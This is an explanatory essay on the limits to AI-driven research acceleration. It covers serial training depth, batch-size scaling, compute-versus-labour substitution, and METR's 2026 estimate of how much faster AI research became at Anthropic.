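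Computers have also shortened the wait for other mathematicians to check a proof. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, in 1998. Referees spent years on it without becoming completely certain, and Hales's team finished a computer-checked version only in 2014. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was already written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, when it was released, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it one day later.

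These results are poor evidence about serial speed, though. The first version of the Riemann proof had 17 million lines. At about ten tokens per line, one copy of a model writing 60 tokens per second would need about a month to write it, and many copies could finish much sooner. A version from five days later had only 76,000 lines, which one copy could write in under four hours. Writing the proof was therefore a small part of the work compared with finding it. The search may have benefited from fast thinking, many parallel attempts, or ideas that people would not have had. Mathematicians had spent more than 160 years on the problem, so better ideas probably mattered a great deal.

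Drug development is at the other extreme. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target for rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and to design the molecule. This took about 18 months and ended in early 2021. The first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval, received the drug in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

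The whole process would then take 10 to 11 years, of which design took about 15%. Even if AI had designed the drug instantly, the process would have been less than 20% faster.

Only part of the waiting is due to biology. In the Phase 2 trial, which Xu and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, 71 patients received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Nearly a year and a half passed between the first dose and the announcement of the results. Most of that time went to finding patients, following them up and analysing the data, and better organisation could shorten some of this. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so AI could also help by choosing ones that are more likely to work, though this would improve the quality of the drugs tested rather than the speed of testing.

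Particle physicists wait for machines. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters found it in 2012 using the Large Hadron Collider, which took 15 years from approval to first collisions. Faster thinkers could have improved the design or analysed the data sooner, but much of those 15 years went to excavation and to building and installing magnets.

### Why a training run takes many steps in a row

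The training run that produces a new model is AI research's version of the collider. In each training update, the computers process a batch of text, calculate how to change each of the model's weights so that the model predicts that text better, and change them all slightly. The updates have to happen one after another because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced.

A company with more chips can process a larger batch in each update. This helps because the best change for a small batch depends partly on which texts happen to be in it, and a larger batch averages out these chance differences. Adding more texts helps less as the batch grows, just as expanding an opinion poll from 100 people to 1,000 helps much more than expanding it from 10,000 to 11,000.

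Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei measured this effect with colleagues in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). They found that the number of updates and the amount of data needed to reach a given performance roughly follow two formulas:

updates = minimum updates × (1 + C/B)

data = minimum data × (1 + B/C)

B is the batch size and C is the critical batch size, at which training needs twice the minimum of both.

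| Batch size | Updates, compared with the minimum | Data, compared with the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| Critical | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times critical | 1.1 times | 11 times |
| 100 times critical | 1.01 times | 101 times |

Increasing the batch size from the critical size to ten times that cuts the number of updates by 45%, but takes 5.5 times as much data and computation. Beyond that point, adding chips barely reduces the number of updates, because the training run still needs a minimum number of them, which is its serial depth.

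The critical size varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues found that it ranged from tens of thousands of images for a standard picture-recognition task to millions of game positions for the complicated video game *Dota 2*.

Each update also takes a minimum amount of time, because data must pass through the layers in order and corrections must travel back through them. Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph combined the two limits in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, assuming that a company wants to finish training within three months. On their baseline assumptions, chips start to spend much of their time waiting for data in runs of more than about 10^28 operations, roughly 100 times the largest run of 2024. Above about 10^31 operations, a run can't finish within three months even if the company accepts a great deal of waste.

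A rough calculation shows why the answer depends on batch size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, mostly in batches of up to 16 million, which took about a million updates. In Erdil's model of ordinary GPUs, one pass through Llama's 126 layers takes at least 5.4 milliseconds, so a forward and a backward pass together take about 11. The other two rows are for a run of 10^31 operations, assuming that the number of weights and the amount of text each grow about 500-fold and that the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights.

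| Training run | Updates | Shortest time per update | Shortest total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 million | 11 ms | 3 hours |
| 10^31 operations, same batch size | 500 million | 52 ms | 300 days |
| 10^31 operations, batches 23 times larger | 22 million | 52 ms | 13 days |

Meta's actual training run used as much computing as 16,384 GPUs provide in 78 days. Those 78 days are several hundred times longer than the serial minimum, so the number of chips limits today's training runs much more than serial depth does.

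Later work suggests that batches can keep growing. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. The critical batch size depended mainly on the amount of data and hardly at all on model size. It grew roughly with the square root of the amount of data, which is the assumption behind the last row of the table. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), Merrill and colleagues found that the critical size starts near zero and rises quickly early in training. By enlarging the batches as training went on, they trained a billion-weight model in 43% fewer updates, with slightly better results. Chips also exchange data faster than Erdil assumed, which shortens the minimum time per update.

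Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, adds another delay because the model has to finish an attempt before the training program can score it. Claude Opus 5.5 can reason for about ten minutes before it answers. If every update had to wait for a new ten-minute attempt, 1,000 updates would take a week. If each attempt took eight hours, they would take 11 months. Developers avoid some of this wait by letting the model start new attempts before the latest update is ready, although the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly older version of itself. A model that writes faster shortens the wait, so higher serial speed helps developers train the next model sooner.

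### Can more thinking replace more computing?

Researchers also run many smaller experiments before they train a new model at full scale. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing in the previous year, mostly on experiments and on models it never released. If AI produced 100 times as many ideas but the company had no more chips to test them on, most of the ideas would have to wait.

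Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is zero, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both thinking and computing, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other. A standard formula is:

progress = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is the amount of research thinking and K is the computing available for experiments. Both start at 1, and a is the weight given to thinking. Amdahl's law is the special case in which σ is 0.5 and computing stays fixed. The next table also keeps computing fixed and sets a to 0.5.

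| σ | Progress with 100 times the thinking | Progress with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 times | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 7.5 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 10 times | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 times | no limit |

The ceiling depends strongly on σ. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited thinking can at most double the pace of research, while at 0.9 the limit is so high that it hardly matters.

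Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected data on staff, wages, chip prices and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies responded by buying far more computing per researcher, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other.

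The answer depended on how Whitfill and Wu measured computing. When they counted all research computing equally, σ was about 2.6, so thinking could easily replace computing. When they counted how many experiments a company could run on models nearly as large as the largest current ones, σ was about −0.1. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, so they interpreted this as roughly zero.

An invented example shows how the same history can lead to both estimates. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 380 times as much of it per researcher. That gives a σ of 2.58. But suppose the largest models also need 1,000 times as much computing as before. A full-size experiment then becomes 100 times more expensive relative to wages, and companies can afford 0.38 times as many per researcher. That cut is small compared with the price rise, which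 implies that companies could hardly do without full-size experiments, and σ comes out at about 0.2.

The dispute is therefore mainly about whether experiments have to grow with the largest models to stay useful. Data from four companies can't settle that, and those companies hired researchers and bought chips for many reasons other than price.

Tom Davidson had already argued, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that computing would not stop a takeoff early on. Four of the arguments are these:

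- Researchers can test many ideas on small models. Companies have been able to afford fewer and fewer experiments at full size, yet progress has not slowed.
- More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments.
- AI that is smarter as well as faster would choose better experiments and learn more from each one.
- Estimates of σ from other industries mostly come from small changes over short periods. With vastly more thinking available, researchers would reorganise their work around the shortage of chips.

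The first argument answers the low estimate most directly, but it is only partly convincing. Some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so a company still needs a few expensive tests on large models. The second argument is stronger, because efficiency gains allow more experiments, just as new chips would. Together, the arguments make a σ near zero unlikely. They don't show that σ is 1 or more, so a ceiling could still appear after the first tenfold speedup.

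### How much faster did AI research get in 2026?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

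Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the finding that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

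According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered this share very uncertain. The index could also exaggerate the gain because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2018 study of batch sizes and later co-founded Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up research there but found it "hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

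Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model reported much larger gains, putting their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If people's own work became 12 times faster and everything else took as long as before, then by Amdahl's law an overall speedup of two would mean that this work had taken up 55% of the time. Making that work infinitely fast would raise the overall speedup only to 2.2. But METR treated the staff's answers as very weak evidence, so the 55% only illustrates how the twofold and 12-fold figures could fit together.

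Controlled experiments are another reason to distrust such reports. In a study from early 2025, programmers using AI took 19% longer to finish tasks. In February METR (2026) reported that some of the same programmers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New participants gained only 4%. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because the experiment tended to miss the people and tasks that AI helped most.

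Code output suggests a gain similar to METR's estimate for Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR researcher Kwa argued that this implies individual researchers were more than twice as productive. Suppose researchers had spent half their time on code, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work. Eliminating coding time would then only have doubled code output, so an eightfold increase suggests that the other work is not such a strict bottleneck. If σ is 1, coding eight times faster makes a researcher √8, or 2.8, times as productive. The argument assumes that the extra code is worth having. A reader objected that easier coding might just let people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often, and some of Kwa's colleagues also disagreed with the assumptions.

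METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, including in computing for experiments. This is the most relevant finding for the dispute over computing, but METR was not confident in it, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing used for training.

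Progress also depends on the computing used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If AI doubles what researchers can do, a sensible company also doubles the computing it gives them. Progress then doubles, but the extra labour alone would have multiplied it by only 1.46. Tadepalli therefore credits AI with 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the acceleration.

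This is partly a matter of accounting, since the company would not have wanted so many chips without AI to use them. But it affects what we can infer about σ from the record. If Anthropic doubled its experimental computing, research could have become twice as fast even with σ near zero. But if computing stayed on its earlier trend, a σ that low is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish how they divide their computing, which would help distinguish these cases.

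Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with faster researchers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested earlier that Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors or might have trained an unusually large model. METR's finding about training compute makes the second explanation less likely for the year as a whole. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures, around the time companies began training models to reason at length. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A new training method can therefore raise scores quickly on some tasks and not on others.

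Serial speed probably explains little of Anthropic's acceleration. The leading models of late 2026 write 50 to 100 tokens per second, close to the speed of a year earlier, while their abilities have improved greatly and companies run many more copies. Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, so most projects still wait for a person to read the results and decide what to do next. If AI takes over more of those decisions, that wait will shrink, and how fast the models write and how long their experiments take will matter more.
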